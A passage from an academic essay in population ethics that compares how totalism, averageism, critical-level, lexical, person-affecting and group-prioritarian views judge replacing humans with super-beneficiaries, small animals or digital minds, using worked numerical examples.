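| Geometrism | 64 | 10,100 | 1 | No |

Prioritarianism favours the small beings more strongly than totalism does, by 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, because the first units of welfare in a life count most and a small being has only those. Someone who adopts prioritarianism out of concern for the badly off therefore ends up with a theory that strongly favours creating large numbers of badly off beings. On the square-root version, the small beings even tie with the super-beneficiaries, though each has only a ten-thousandth of a super-beneficiary's welfare. The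 tie is exact only because of the round numbers used here. With a cube root, which gives still more priority to the worse off, the small beings score about 21,500 and the super-beneficiaries about 4,600.

Sufficientarian views differ on this case. As the table shows, adding up welfare after capping it at the level that counts as enough favours the small beings. But if a welfare of 1 is enough, counting those who have enough favours the humans, because all 100 humans reach that level and none of the small beings do. Minimising the total shortfall from that level also favours the humans, because the shortfall is zero in the human world and 99,000 in the other.

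On averageism, the very first replacement reduces the average from 1 to about 0.099. Each replacement adds 9 units of welfare and 999 individuals, or about 0.009 units per added individual, and the average never falls that low. Critical-level views have the same threshold. Replacement is an improvement when

1,000(0.01 − *c*) > 1 − *c*,

which requires *c* to be below 9/999, again about 0.009. A critical level of just 1% of a human's welfare is therefore enough to favour the humans here, while against super-beneficiaries it would have to be above 111.

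A variable-value view counts against replacing humans with the small beings only where its curve has flattened. With an upper limit of 100, the curve is almost flat at 1,000 individuals. With a limit of ten billion, it is still nearly straight at 100,000, so the view favors replacement, as totalism does. With that same limit, however, the view counts against replacing all the people now alive. The result changes at about 100 million humans, because the small beings who would replace them are then so numerous that extra ones add almost nothing.

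Whether an egalitarian theory favours the small beings depends on which measure of welfare it combines with equality. Everyone within each world is equally well off, so neither world is penalised for inequality. A theory that subtracts the penalty from average welfare therefore scores the humans at 1 and the small beings at 0.01. Tarsney and Thomas also describe a version that subtracts the penalty from total welfare, which scores the small beings at 1,000 and the humans at 100.

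### Critical levels for different species

Among additive theories, critical-level views seem best able to avoid the conclusion that small, barely happy beings should replace humans. Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, argues that these views can't deal with animals, because they must either apply one critical level to every species or give each species its own, and both options have serious problems.

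A single critical level keeps small beings from replacing us, but it has the awkward implication that adding nearly any happy animal makes the world worse. On O'Brien's figures, a happy mouse has a lifetime welfare of about 0.006. If the critical level is 0.5, adding any mouse makes the world worse, no matter how well its life goes by the standards of mice. Adding two happy mice lowers the value of the world by about 0.99, while adding a human whose life is worse than nothing, at −0.4, lowers it by only 0.9.

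Separate levels would avoid this. Cato and Ishida (2022) report in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels* that earlier writers set the human level higher than the animal one, on the grounds that humans care about their own past and future in a way that mice do not. But a higher human level makes replacement easier to justify. With a human level of 0.5, a human adds only 0.5 to the world instead of nearly 1, and the small beings add more than 0.5 if their own level is below 0.0095.

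Separate critical levels for humans and animals can lead to what Williamson calls the "animal repugnant conclusion", that enough barely happy animals are better than any number of very happy humans. Cato and Ishida prove that when the human level is higher, this follows only if the animal level is exactly zero. But they add that a similar conclusion still follows whenever the human level is significantly higher, because some animals will then be above their critical level while humans with the same welfare are below theirs.

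Setting the human level below the animal one blocks the conclusion, but a human life then adds more value than an animal life with the same welfare. A version that puts the human species first and considers animals only to break ties also blocks the conclusion, and Cato and Ishida describe it as speciesist. On either version, the value of a population depends on who has the welfare as well as how much there is. They argue that the biological difference can't justify this without a moral premise, perhaps that it is good to exercise the capacities characteristic of one's kind.

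### When past animals settle the verdict

Averageism opposes replacement by small beings in the table because the table includes nobody else. Tarsney and Thomas's result about large numbers of unaffected lives shows how much this matters. Call those lives the background population, and let its average welfare be *b* and its size *Z*. If an option adds *n* individuals with total welfare *T*, the average over everyone is

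*b* + (*T* − *bn*) / (*n* + *Z*).

The expression *T* − *bn* is the option's score on a critical-level view with critical level *b*. When *Z* is very large, *n* + *Z* is almost the same for every option, so the option with the higher critical-level score has the higher overall average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views converge on the same ranking.

Since a critical-level view favours the small beings when its level is below about 0.009, averageism also favours them if the background average is below about 0.009 and the background is large enough. For example, if everyone in the background has a welfare of zero, adding 100 humans gives the same overall average as adding 100,000 small beings when there are 11,000 background lives. Averageism favours the small beings if there are more background lives than that. If the background average is above about 0.009, averageism favours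 the humans however large the background is.

The background population is very large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. Most were small animals that died young, so their average welfare is probably close to zero and possibly negative. If it is zero, the case for replacing ten billion humans would require about 10¹² background lives, far fewer than there have been. If humans could keep up their present numbers until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, there would be about 10¹⁷ humans to replace, and the required background would rise to about 10¹⁹ lives. Past mammals alone might be too few, but past vertebrates would be enough.

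The verdict could reverse if most of the background consists of advanced alien civilisations, since nobody knows how well off they would be. It could also reverse if only humans count, because the about 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived presumably averaged well above 0.009. But an averageist who doesn't count past mice needs a reason to count future mouse-like minds. If those minds don't count either, replacing us with them would amount to human extinction.

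One might instead give simpler animals less weight. Tarsney and Thomas mention Shelly Kagan's suggestion that a mouse might count for a fiftieth as much as a human. At that weight, the 1,000 small beings have a combined value of 0.2, so even totalism favours the human. But O'Brien's mice would still outweigh humans by 3 to 1. Tarsney and Thomas object that such weights seem incompatible with equal consideration.

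Averageism therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but implies something very similar, which Tarsney and Thomas call Repugnant Addition. For any group of people with excellent lives, there is a possible background population to which it would be better to add some larger group with lives barely worth living instead. They find this nearly as counterintuitive as the Repugnant Conclusion.

One theory that Tarsney and Thomas examine favors the humans over the small beings. It gives the most weight to the welfare of the worst-off person and reduces the weight by a constant factor for each better-off person. With a factor of 0.99 and a background population at zero welfare, the 100 humans contribute about 63 times as much value as the small beings, however large the background is. But the theory also has an implication that Tarsney and Thomas call crazy: adding a single life slightly below the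 best in the background can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

### Higher goods

A world of mice would have no music, philosophy or deep friendship, and most people would probably miss these rather than a high average level of welfare. Mill thought that pleasures of this kind were superior to simpler ones, and Parfit wrote of "the best things in life". Lexical views make this superiority absolute. On the version Thornley describes, the population with the larger total of higher goods is better, and lower goods matter only when those totals are equal.

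Suppose that each human in the running example has 1 unit of higher goods and each mouse has none. The 100 humans then have 100 units and any number of mice have zero, so no population of mice could be better than the humans, or even than a single human. This protects humans much more strongly than a critical level does, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of how efficient mice are.

The view protects humans only against beings with no higher goods. Among beings that have any, it is simply totalism about those goods. Super-beneficiaries with 100 units each have 100,000 units in total and win as easily as before. Small digital minds with 0.01 units each would also win, by 1,000 units to 100. The view could therefore favour replacing us with digital minds that each enjoy a little poetry and use a thousandth of the resources we do, but not with a trillion contented mice.

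The view also needs a boundary somewhere. O'Brien notes that a sequence of species leading from humans to simpler animals could run through our ancestors, such as *Homo erectus*, with only a small change at each stage. Thornley argues that lexical views face a dilemma at some stage in such a sequence. Either a single life is better than any number of very slightly worse ones, or enough of the slightly worse lives would be no worse than any number of the better lives, although no number of them would be better than even one. Both are hard to believe, but Thornley thinks that theories without lexical priority have a similar problem at the boundary between good and bad lives, where the pain of two extra hangnails could determine whether a long and eventful life makes the world better or worse. He concludes that the dilemma gives little reason to prefer those theories.

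O'Brien considers the more moderate claim that higher pleasures contain vastly but only finitely more welfare than lower ones. Because resources limit the number of mice, a large enough finite difference would make humans the more efficient species. On his figures, a human life would have to contain more than 150 times as much welfare as he assumed. Totalism would then favour filling the planet with as many humans as could live well, paving over the wilderness to make room. He finds this "human world" more attractive than one of mice, but both lack wild animals and a variety of species, and he takes this as a reason to look for a richer theory than totalism.

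### Ranking the mice higher and having reason to create them

O'Brien separates two problems for totalism. The axiological problem is that the theory ranks a vast population of barely happy beings above a smaller flourishing one. The normative problem is that if such a world would be better, and we have some reason to make the world better, we seem to have some reason to bring it about. O'Brien's reply to those who accept the ranking, and so may not see a second problem, is that people often trust their judgements about what to do in possible cases more than their judgements about the value of impossible ones. A theory that conflicts with both kinds of judgement is therefore worse off than a theory that conflicts with only one.

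Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö both accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and each has a reply that makes it seem harmless in practice. Huemer argues that totalism doesn't recommend crowding the Earth with people whose lives are barely worth living. Doubling the population might more than halve average welfare, which would lower the total. A larger population would also have more inventors and artists, so up to a point it might even be happier. The largest total probably comes from a large population that is still fairly well off.

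O'Brien replies that this depends on everyone being human. Mice need so few resources that replacing humans with them would probably raise total welfare, but even very happy mice have far less lifetime welfare than humans do. So there is a trade-off between total and average welfare when the choice includes different species.

Tännsjö stresses that the enormous population in Parfit's example is only imaginary. If ten billion people have excellent lives, it would take more than a trillion people with a hundredth of their welfare to exceed the total. O'Brien cites a survey of 65 estimates of how many people the Earth can support. Most were between 8 and 16 billion, and only one was as high as a trillion. Small animals, however, could reach such numbers. Fish farms alone raised between 51 and 167 billion fish in 2017, along with at least 250 billion crustaceans. Many farmed animals have terrible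 lives, but farmers are trying to produce cheap food. Someone aiming to produce welfare could choose a species that does well in crowded conditions and treat it better.

O'Brien himself offers a further reply, that nobody could create a vast human population without controlling people's reproduction, which would be impractical and wrong. Controlling how mice breed is much easier, and it seems less objectionable because mice don't make considered choices about having offspring. Software would presumably be even easier to multiply.

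Sebo gives two practical replies. We know little about how to give insects good lives, particularly when they produce huge numbers of young that soon die, and helping humanity survive may do more for total welfare in the long run than creating small animals now. O'Brien answers that people can feed captive small mammals and limit their breeding, and that only some ways of helping humans today will make us better able to help small animals later. Saving people's lives might even lower total welfare if those people eat factory-farmed animals. Sebo expects his second reply to replace one surprising conclusion with another. He thinks we are probably not required to prioritize creating small animals in the near future, but may be required to create very different kinds of beings in the far future.

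O'Brien concedes that a world of mice may be socially impossible, because few people are committed totalists and hardly anyone else would cooperate. Small steps towards it would still be possible. Food for a mouse costs about £7 a year, so a totalist who takes the argument seriously has some reason to start a colony.

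## Person-affecting views and incomparability

Nearly every theory so far counts the welfare of beings who might never exist in favour of a world that contains them, which is why ten super-beneficiaries can outweigh one human. Person-affecting views reject or restrict this step. Jan Narveson gave them a slogan in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, thinks this neutrality is our most common intuition and finds it in public policy. When economists value a safer road, they count the people it saves but leave out their future descendants, whose total welfare would be far greater.

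Hong distinguishes two kinds of person-affecting view. On a strong view, one world is better than another only if it is better for someone, and worse only if it is worse for someone. A weak view applies this condition to only one important respect in which worlds can be better or worse, so a world can be better overall without being better for anyone.

Both kinds depend on a claim about non-existence. Hong assumes that someone with a good life is neither better off, worse off nor equally well off in a world where they never exist. Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, argues for this because "better for" relates two lives, and someone who never exists has only one of the two. He also argues that there would be no facts about the missing life to make it better or worse than the other. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, disagrees. He thinks that existing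 can be better for a person than not existing, provided the person exists to stand in the relation, and that it makes sense to wish, for someone's sake, that they had never been born. Person-affecting views can resist replacement only if existence can't benefit people. If it can, each super-beneficiary gains 100 by coming into existence, and Bader accepts that a person-affecting view could then coincide with total utilitarianism.

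### The non-identity problem

The best-known difficulty for strong views is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. In Hong's version, we can conserve or exploit the environment, and our choice affects who will exist later.

| | People alive now | Future group A | Future group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | – | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 | – |

A strong person-affecting view implies that exploiting is not worse than conserving, though conserving seems clearly better. If we exploit, the people in group B never exist, so they are not worse off. The people in group A have mediocre lives, but they would not otherwise have existed, and the people alive now gain. Exploiting is therefore worse for nobody. Shulman and Bostrom similarly infer that a strict person-affecting view gives us no moral reason to reduce the impact of climate change on future generations.

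In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit distinguishes cases in which the same people exist in both outcomes, cases in which different people exist but their number stays the same, and cases in which the number changes. He thinks the last kind raises the hardest questions. Hong's ten-for-one replacement changes the number. Replacing 100 humans with 100 super-beneficiaries does not, and the choice between groups A and B need not.

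### Killing people or having no children

Super-beneficiaries could replace humans in two ways. In the first, someone kills the 100 humans of the running example halfway through their lives, leaving each with a welfare of 0.5 instead of 1. The resources those humans would have used then sustain 500 super-beneficiaries. In the second, the humans live out their lives but have no children, and 1,000 super-beneficiaries exist in place of the next 100 humans. Mogensen draws the same distinction for human extinction. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, so extinction differs from an ordinary succession of deaths in that nobody outlives those who die.

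The killing makes 100 people worse off and benefits no one, since Hong assumes that the super-beneficiaries don't gain by existing. A strong view therefore naturally implies that the killing makes the world worse. This implication needs a further principle, that a world is worse if it is worse for someone and better for nobody, because Hong's definition gives only a necessary condition for a world to be worse. The childless succession is worse for nobody, because the 100 humans who would have come next never exist. On a strong view, it makes the world neither better nor worse.

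Some people alive now would mind having no descendants. A strong view can count their disappointment, but not the lives their children would have had.

Humans might also become super-beneficiaries. Mogensen describes a future in which no human organisms remain but billions of minds run on computers, descended from scans of human brains. If a woman survived such a scan and her welfare then rose from 1 to 100, the change would be better for her and worse for nobody, so a strong view could count it as an improvement. This reasoning applies only if she is still the same person afterwards, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that radically altering someone's psychology might destroy personal identity.

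### Incomparable, not equally good

Hong proves that even if replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries makes the world neither better nor worse, a strong view can't accept that the two worlds are equally good. The proof uses three worlds. The first is the human world. The second is the world after one replacement, with 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries, one of whom is called Super Siri. The third is exactly like the second except that Siri's welfare is 100 times higher.

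The third world is better than the second, because it is better for Siri and worse for nobody. If the second were exactly as good as the human world, the third would be better than the human world too. But Siri doesn't exist in the human world, and the 99 people who exist in both are no better off in the third. On a strong person-affecting view, the third therefore can't be better than the human world, so the second and the human world can't be equally good and must be incomparable. The same argument applies to any two worlds in Hong's sequence.

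Hong concludes that on such a view any two different populations are incomparable. His proof doesn't quite establish this, and he grants in a footnote that a strong view may favour a world with an extra person if everyone else is better off in it.

The principle used above to rank the killing as worse creates a more serious problem. *The Person Affecting Restriction* notes that restricting betterness to what is better for someone leads to non-transitive orderings in cases where different people would exist. Suppose that one world contains Dora at 2 and Emil at 1, a second contains Emil at 2 and Faye at 1, and a third contains Faye at 2 and Dora at 1. Only Emil exists in both the first and second worlds, and he is better off in the second. Only Faye exists in both the second and third, and she is better off in the third. Only Dora exists in both the third and first, and she is better off in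 the first, so the ranking is circular. A strong view can avoid this by comparing only worlds that contain the same people, but then it cannot rank the killing as worse, because the killing brings new beings into existence.

### Bader's same-number view

Bader objects that ordinary total utilitarianism treats people as mere containers of value, which may be replaced with others that hold more. He wants a theory on which a population's value consists only in how good things are for its members, taken together. He also wants it to be impartial, so that it makes no difference who has which life, even when we swap actual people for merely possible ones (a form of the anonymity condition). Since he also denies that existence and non-existence are comparable, he concludes that of two populations of the same size, the one with the higher total welfare is better, and that populations of different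 sizes are not comparable.

This deals with the non-identity problem when the same number of people would exist under either choice. If each group in the table has one member, conserving gives a total of 200 and exploiting gives 160, so conserving is better.

Hong cites Bader's view as similar to the strong views that resist replacement. It does resist ten-for-one replacement, because each step adds nine individuals. But if a single super-beneficiary replaces the human, the number of individuals stays the same and total welfare rises by 99. Bader's rule implies that this makes the world better, though he doesn't discuss such a case. By the same rule, a population of 100 super-beneficiaries is better than one of 100 humans, as Egalitarian Dominance also implies.

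The rule therefore implies that no population containing humans is the best that the resources could sustain. Replacing a human with a super-beneficiary gives a population of the same size that is better and uses fewer resources. Bader's view doesn't settle how many super-beneficiaries there should be.

Its implications for killing are even stranger. Someone who dies early has still existed, so killing 100 humans and creating 500 super-beneficiaries raises the number of individuals who ever exist from 100 to 600, which makes the two outcomes incomparable. If the killing also prevented 500 human births, 600 individuals would exist in either case, and the outcome with the killing would count as better.

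One could avoid these results by dropping the impartiality and going back to a strong view that keeps track of individuals. But then the non-identity problem returns, because choosing group B at 100 over group A at 50 *is* one-for-one replacement by better-off people. Anyone who thinks that conserving is better, but that replacing humanity one for one is not, has to find some difference between the cases other than how well off the individuals are. (There may be trouble for person-affecting views either way: Thornley (2024), in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues against every variety of them by means of an expanded version of the problem.)

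### Extra weight for existing people

Weak views also allow conserving to be better, since it may do better in other respects, such as total welfare. Hong points out that, for the same reason, they allow replacement to be better overall. Whether they imply that replacement is better overall depends on how much weight they give to existing people.

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* describes person-affecting views in general as making the importance of someone's welfare depend on facts about when or whether they exist. Suppose one such view counts existing people's welfare *m* times as much as the welfare of people whose existence depends on our choice, and that killing a human with a welfare of 1 still to come would free enough resources for ten super-beneficiaries with a welfare of 100 each. The loss counts for *m* and the gain for 1,000, so the killing makes the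 world worse only if *m* exceeds 1,000. Sparing an older person requires the same weight, because someone with half as much welfare to come also needs about half the resources. If the replacements are small efficient beings, the gain is only 10, so *m* need only exceed 10.

A weight of 1,000 has unacceptable implications in the non-identity case. Again with one person in each group, conserving scores 100*m* + 100 and exploiting scores 110*m* + 50, so exploiting scores higher once *m* exceeds 5. No single weight, therefore, both rules out replacing existing humans and gives the intuitive verdict that conserving is better, even when the replacements are the small beings.

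The extra weight, *m*, doesn't apply to humans who don't exist yet. Replacing the next 100 humans with 1,000 super-beneficiaries therefore produces an unweighted net gain of 99,900. If each of the 100 people now alive loses 0.1 by having no descendants, their combined loss counts as 10*m*, so *m* would have to exceed 9,990 to make the succession worse.

Bader would reject the whole calculation because he holds that what is good for people and what is good impersonally are two kinds of value with no common unit, so no number such as *m* could trade one off against the other. One world could then be better than another only if it were at least as good in both respects. He also thinks that populations of different sizes can't be compared in terms of what is good for people, so a weak view of this sort implies nothing about whether a replacement that changes the number of individuals is better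 or worse.

### Neutral ranges

We can also state Narveson's slogan in terms of welfare levels alone, without reference to who already exists. Broome considers a "neutral range" of levels at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding someone whose life is full of suffering is bad, and adding someone with an extremely good life may be good, but we seem to be neutral about adding people at many levels in between.

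Adding a person within the neutral range must produce a world that is incomparable with the original. As in Hong's proof, the two worlds can't be equally good, because adding her at welfare level 2 is better than adding her at level 1, so the two results can't both be exactly as good as the original.

In the usual formal version, called critical-range utilitarianism, one population is better than another if it ranks higher at every critical level in the range, and the two are incomparable if their ranking differs between levels. The verdicts depend on where the range begins and ends. The table shows the verdicts for several ranges in the running example and in the killing described above.

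| Neutral range | 1,000 super-beneficiaries instead of 100 humans | 100 super-beneficiaries instead of 100 humans | 100,000 small beings instead of 100 humans | Killing 100 humans for 500 super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only zero (totalism) | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| 0 to 10 | Better | Better | Incomparable | Better |
| 0.5 to 10 | Better | Better | Worse | Better |
| 0 to 200 | Incomparable | Better | Incomparable | Incomparable |
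| Every level | Incomparable | Better | Incomparable | Incomparable |

The last row gives exactly Bader's ordering. Ranges that stop a little above the human level may keep small beings from counting as an improvement, but adding super-beneficiaries is still good because they are so well off. The ten-for-one replacement is incomparable only if the range extends above 111, the same threshold as for a single critical level. No range affects the one-for-one replacement, because the critical level cancels out.

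In *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, Gustafsson (2019) notes a drawback of the standard version, which implies that for every population of bad lives, there is some population of good lives that it is not worse than. If critical levels range from 0 to 10, for example, a population of 100 humans in torment at minus 1 is not worse than one of 111 small beings at 0.01. The small beings have the higher total welfare, but at a critical level of 10 their population has slightly less value because there are more of them. Gustafsson defends a variant that avoids this implication by adding a fourth category, "undistinguishedness", to the good, the bad and the neutral.

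### Losses that new lives can swallow

The last column of the table contains no "worse", although the killing costs 100 people half their lives. This is an instance of Broome's main objection to neutral ranges, that their neutrality is "greedy": it can swallow up real losses. His argument uses three worlds, which we can adapt to this case:

- In the first, 100 humans live full lives at welfare 1.
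- In the second, the same humans live the same lives, and 500 super-beneficiaries also exist who, through bad luck, have a welfare of only 1 each.
- In the third, someone kills the humans halfway through their lives, at 0.5, and the 500 super-beneficiaries have 100 each.

If a welfare level of 1 is in the neutral range, the second world is not worse than the first. The third world is better than the second, because it has the same 600 individuals and the humans lose 50 in total while the super-beneficiaries gain 49,500. So the third world is not worse than the first. If it were, the second would be too, since the second is worse than the third.

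Intuitively, killing 100 people is bad and adding 500 happy beings is neutral, and something bad together with something neutral ought to be bad. Broome's example is climate change, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people and to change the size of the population for centuries. If changes in population are neutral in this greedy way, they will probably make the combined effect neutral despite the deaths, and we would have to conclude that climate change is not bad overall. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the neutral range.

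The same reasoning applies to killing under the strong view. A strong view also implies that merely adding people never makes a world worse. If it allows large gains to outweigh small losses among the same people, and if "better than" is transitive, it can't imply that the killing is worse either.

Rabinowicz thinks the objection confuses two senses of "neutral". A neutral addition might leave the world's value unchanged, in which case it couldn't cancel a loss. Or it might only make the world neither better nor worse, and then there is no reason to expect it to leave unaffected how other changes count. He also points out that Broome's own theory has the same problem. Broome replaces the range with a single neutral level whose position is vague. If that level might lie anywhere from 0 to 200, it is indeterminate whether the killing makes the world worse.

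This is a good defence of the coherence of neutral ranges. But it is of little use to someone who adopted a person-affecting view to argue that killing people to make room for happier beings makes things worse. They need another basis for that claim, such as a duty not to kill.

Rabinowicz also takes from Broome the worry that the incomparability looks ad hoc. Standard examples of incomparability involve a clash between different values, such as loyalty to one's mother and loyalty to one's country, but a world with one more happy person has more of the same value. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga trace incomparability in population ethics to the difficulty of determining what makes a life valuable and the difficulty of comparing the welfare of different individuals. Both difficulties are greater when one of the individuals is a computer program, which makes incomparability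 between humans and digital minds somewhat less surprising.

### Good lives and bad lives

Few people extend Narveson's neutrality to miserable lives. Most accept what philosophers call the asymmetry, the view that we have no reason to create a life just because it would be good, but do have a reason not to create one that would be bad.

Person-affecting views have difficulty explaining the second half of the asymmetry, that there is reason not to create a miserable life. If non-existence can't be compared with a happy life, it presumably can't be compared with a miserable one either. Bader, in *The asymmetry*, accepts that adding a miserable life doesn't make the world worse, but argues that there is still a reason against adding one. He considers a life that gets steadily worse from the start, so that each shorter version would have been better than any longer one. These versions are comparable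 because the same individual exists in each. Someone choosing among them would always have reason to pick a shorter one, and the limit of ever shorter lives is no life at all. Bader therefore places the asymmetry in our reasons, not in the value of outcomes. *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2020) explores an account that places it in value, on which a bad life is worse for a person than not existing, but a good life is neither better, worse nor equally good.

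If some humans and some digital minds would be miserable, the asymmetry could rank the humans above the digital minds, but it would rank an empty world above both. Suppose that one of the 1,000 super-beneficiaries has a welfare of minus 100 and one of the 100 humans has minus 1. If good lives counted for nothing and bad lives counted in full, the super-beneficiaries would score minus 100, the humans minus 1, and an empty world zero. For this reason, some people have argued that the asymmetry makes human extinction desirable.

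In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen replies that this argument misunderstands the kind of neutrality that the asymmetry involves. The argument assumes that adding happy lives leaves a world's value unchanged. If adding them instead makes the world incomparable with what it was, then adding them along with one miserable life need not make the world worse overall, just as adding them alongside the killings did not. The human world therefore need not be worse than an empty one. But the same is true of the 999 happy super-beneficiaries and the one miserable life among them, so this reading also removes the case against the super-beneficiaries.

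Some versions of the asymmetry may even support creating super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom mention views on which we must ensure that the future's total welfare is above zero, but need not fill the future with happiness. If the future will contain a great deal of suffering, creating happy super-beneficiaries would offset it efficiently.

### After super-beneficiaries exist

Person-affecting views protect existing humans only while the super-beneficiaries do not yet exist. Shulman and Bostrom observe that once they do, these views no longer complicate the comparison. Suppose that ten super-beneficiaries already exist and that the resources one human needs would double the length of their lives. They would gain 1,000 in total and the human would lose 1. Everyone now exists, so the extra weight *m* multiplies both the gain and the loss and cancels out. Unless some other principle applies,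 the resources should go to the super-beneficiaries.

If subjective time is what matters, faster hardware can give a digital mind that already exists thousands of extra years of life, and a person-affecting view counts those gains in full.

Humanity could therefore be displaced in two steps, neither of which makes the world worse on a typical person-affecting view. First someone creates super-beneficiaries without harming anyone, and then someone transfers our resources to them. These steps have the same structure as Broome's three worlds. Nicholas Agar, whose argument Shulman and Bostrom report, concludes that we have a moral reason to oppose creating such beings because of the claims they would have on us once they exist.

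A person-affecting view can take that reason into account if the people who would lose out are already alive, but the reason is harder to extend to their descendants. Creating super-beneficiaries would change events enough to affect which humans are born later, so later humans who had too little would not be worse off than they would otherwise have been. Shulman and Bostrom accept that on this kind of view there would presumably be no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries for the sake of those later humans.

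### What incomparability permits

At most, then, a strong view implies that a childless succession by super-beneficiaries is not better than a human future, whereas totalism and averageism imply that it is much better. On Rabinowicz's account, one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and in a typical case of incomparability we may prefer either. If the two futures are incomparable in this way, someone who prefers the human future makes no mistake, even though the other contains a thousand times as much welfare.

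But someone who prefers the super-beneficiaries makes no mistake either, so a strong view does not meet Hong's requirement that replacing humanity entirely be worse. It is neutral about creating happy beings, whether human children or machines, so it gives us no more reason to create the next generation of humans than to create super-beneficiaries in their place.

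## Giving weight to groups

Hong designed Group Prioritarianism to rank a world that humans share with super-beneficiaries above one with only super-beneficiaries. Like prioritarianism, it gives more weight to welfare that goes to the worse off, but it applies this weighting to groups instead of individuals.

### Priority for the worse-off group

Hong motivates the view with three cases. In the first, an employer chooses between two equally qualified and well-off candidates, one from a historically privileged group and the other from a historically marginalised one. One might think hiring the second would do more good, although giving priority to worse-off individuals cannot explain why. In the second, we can either protect a habitat, so that 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare a year, or destroy it to build a mall that gives 1,000 much better-off humans 1 unit a year each. The mall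 produces more welfare, but losing the bears may seem worse. In the third, two groups are equally well off now, but one oppressed the other in the past. Transferring some welfare to the group that suffered may seem better, even if the total stays the same.

People often take such cases to show that diversity or justice has value apart from welfare. Hong explains them by welfare alone. If fairness favours the worse-off of two people, perhaps it also favours the worse-off of two groups. He therefore gives a population of humans and super-beneficiaries the value

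*g*(*W*ₛ) + *g*(*W*ₕ),

where *W*ₛ is the super-beneficiaries' total welfare, *W*ₕ is the humans' total welfare, and *g* is an increasing, concave function. Within each group he simply adds up welfare, as a totalist would. With the square root as *g*, protecting the bears is better whenever the humans' total without the mall is above 125 units a year.

The formula can favour keeping humans for the same reason. Once the super-beneficiaries' total welfare is very large, another ten of them add little to *g*(*W*ₛ), while the last few humans may make a large difference to *g*(*W*ₕ).

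### How much humanity would keep

Let the available resources be 100 units, each enough for one human at welfare 1. Humans get *x* units and super-beneficiaries get the other *y*, which they turn into welfare *e* times as efficiently. The value of the outcome is *g*(*x*) + *g*(*ey*). If a little more for humans would add more value than it cost, the division could be better, and the same goes for a little more for super-beneficiaries. At the best division the two effects are equal:

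*g*′(*x*) = *e* · *g*′(*ey*).

A convenient family of functions is *g*(*w*) = *w*^(1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*), with the logarithm at *r* = 1. *Eigenism* (2026), a preprint on ethics for a future shared by humans and AI, notes that welfare economists often use such "isoelastic" functions to model prioritarianism. A higher *r* gives more priority to the worse off, and *r* = 1/2 ranks outcomes exactly as the square root does. Since *g*′(*w*) = *w*^(−*r*), the condition becomes *y*/*x* = *e*^((1 − *r*)/*r*), and the share of resources that goes to humans is

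1 / (1 + *e*^((1 − *r*)/*r*)).

| Function | Human share at *e* = 10 (small efficient beings) | At *e* = 1,000 (super-beneficiaries) | At *e* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (*r* = 1/2) | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Logarithm (*r* = 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| *r* = 2 | 76% | 97% | 99% |

Hong reports the square-root figures and the even split for the logarithm. He notes that the square-root division at *e* = 10,000 matches Shulman and Bostrom's guess. But the theory does not determine the value of *r*, and changing *r* alone moves the human share from almost nothing to almost everything.

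Only efficiency appears in the formula, so the division of resources doesn't depend on whether humanity's rivals are ecstatic or barely happy. A group of small efficient beings would get the same share as a group of super-beneficiaries if the two were equally efficient. Humans keep more when the rivals are the small beings only because those beings are less efficient. When *r* is above 1, a group that becomes more efficient gets fewer resources, because it needs less to reach a given total welfare. As *r* rises without limit, the human share at *e* = 1,000 approaches 99.9%, the division at which both groups have the same total welfare.

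The square-root version gives humans almost no protection from replacement. Their 0.1% share of the resources in the running example would sustain only a tenth of a human. Since there can't be a tenth of a human, the choice is between 990 super-beneficiaries with one human, which scores 315.6, and 1,000 super-beneficiaries with no humans, which scores 316.2. The formula therefore favours replacing all 100 humans. It favours keeping any only if the resources could sustain at least 251 humans. With enough for ten billion, it would keep about ten million.

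The logarithm does better, because in a sequence that starts with some super-beneficiaries, replacements improve the world until 50 humans are left and make it worse after that. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the formula applied to today's world, the absence of super-beneficiaries would be infinitely bad, and creating one would matter more than anything we could do for humans. Hong therefore needs a separate rule for groups that don't yet exist.

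### Creating new groups

Hong shows the need for such a rule with a different case. Suppose a single group has a total welfare of 1,000. Someone divides it into bald and non-bald people by oppressing the bald a little, so that the non-bald have a total of 500 and the bald slightly less. Under many concave functions, the two groups together score more than the original group did. With the square root, for example, the score rises from 31.6 to about 44.7. Even if harsher oppression cut the bald group's total from 500 to 86, the division would still count as an improvement.

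Ordinary prioritarianism faces a similar problem with individuals. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* (Francis 2022) discusses the objection that, under prioritarianism, a smaller total of welfare can be better if it is spread thinly over more people. A prioritarian can at least reply that the extra people have lives of their own, whereas in Hong's case nobody new exists and only the grouping has changed.

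Some functions reverse the effect. Hong assumes that *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) is at least *g*(*x* + *y*) for every increasing concave *g*, but this can fail when *g*(0) is negative. With *r* = 2, the united group scores −0.001 and two groups at 500 together score −0.004, so dividing people makes things worse. Uniting two groups therefore makes things better even if nearly three-quarters of everyone's welfare is lost, which is no more plausible than the original result.

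Hong responds with the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, that populations containing different groups are incomparable. He adapts Narveson's slogan to say that we should favour making groups happy but be neutral about making happy groups. Creating a new group by oppression then doesn't make the world better, but it doesn't make it worse either, which Hong admits is an unsavoury consequence.

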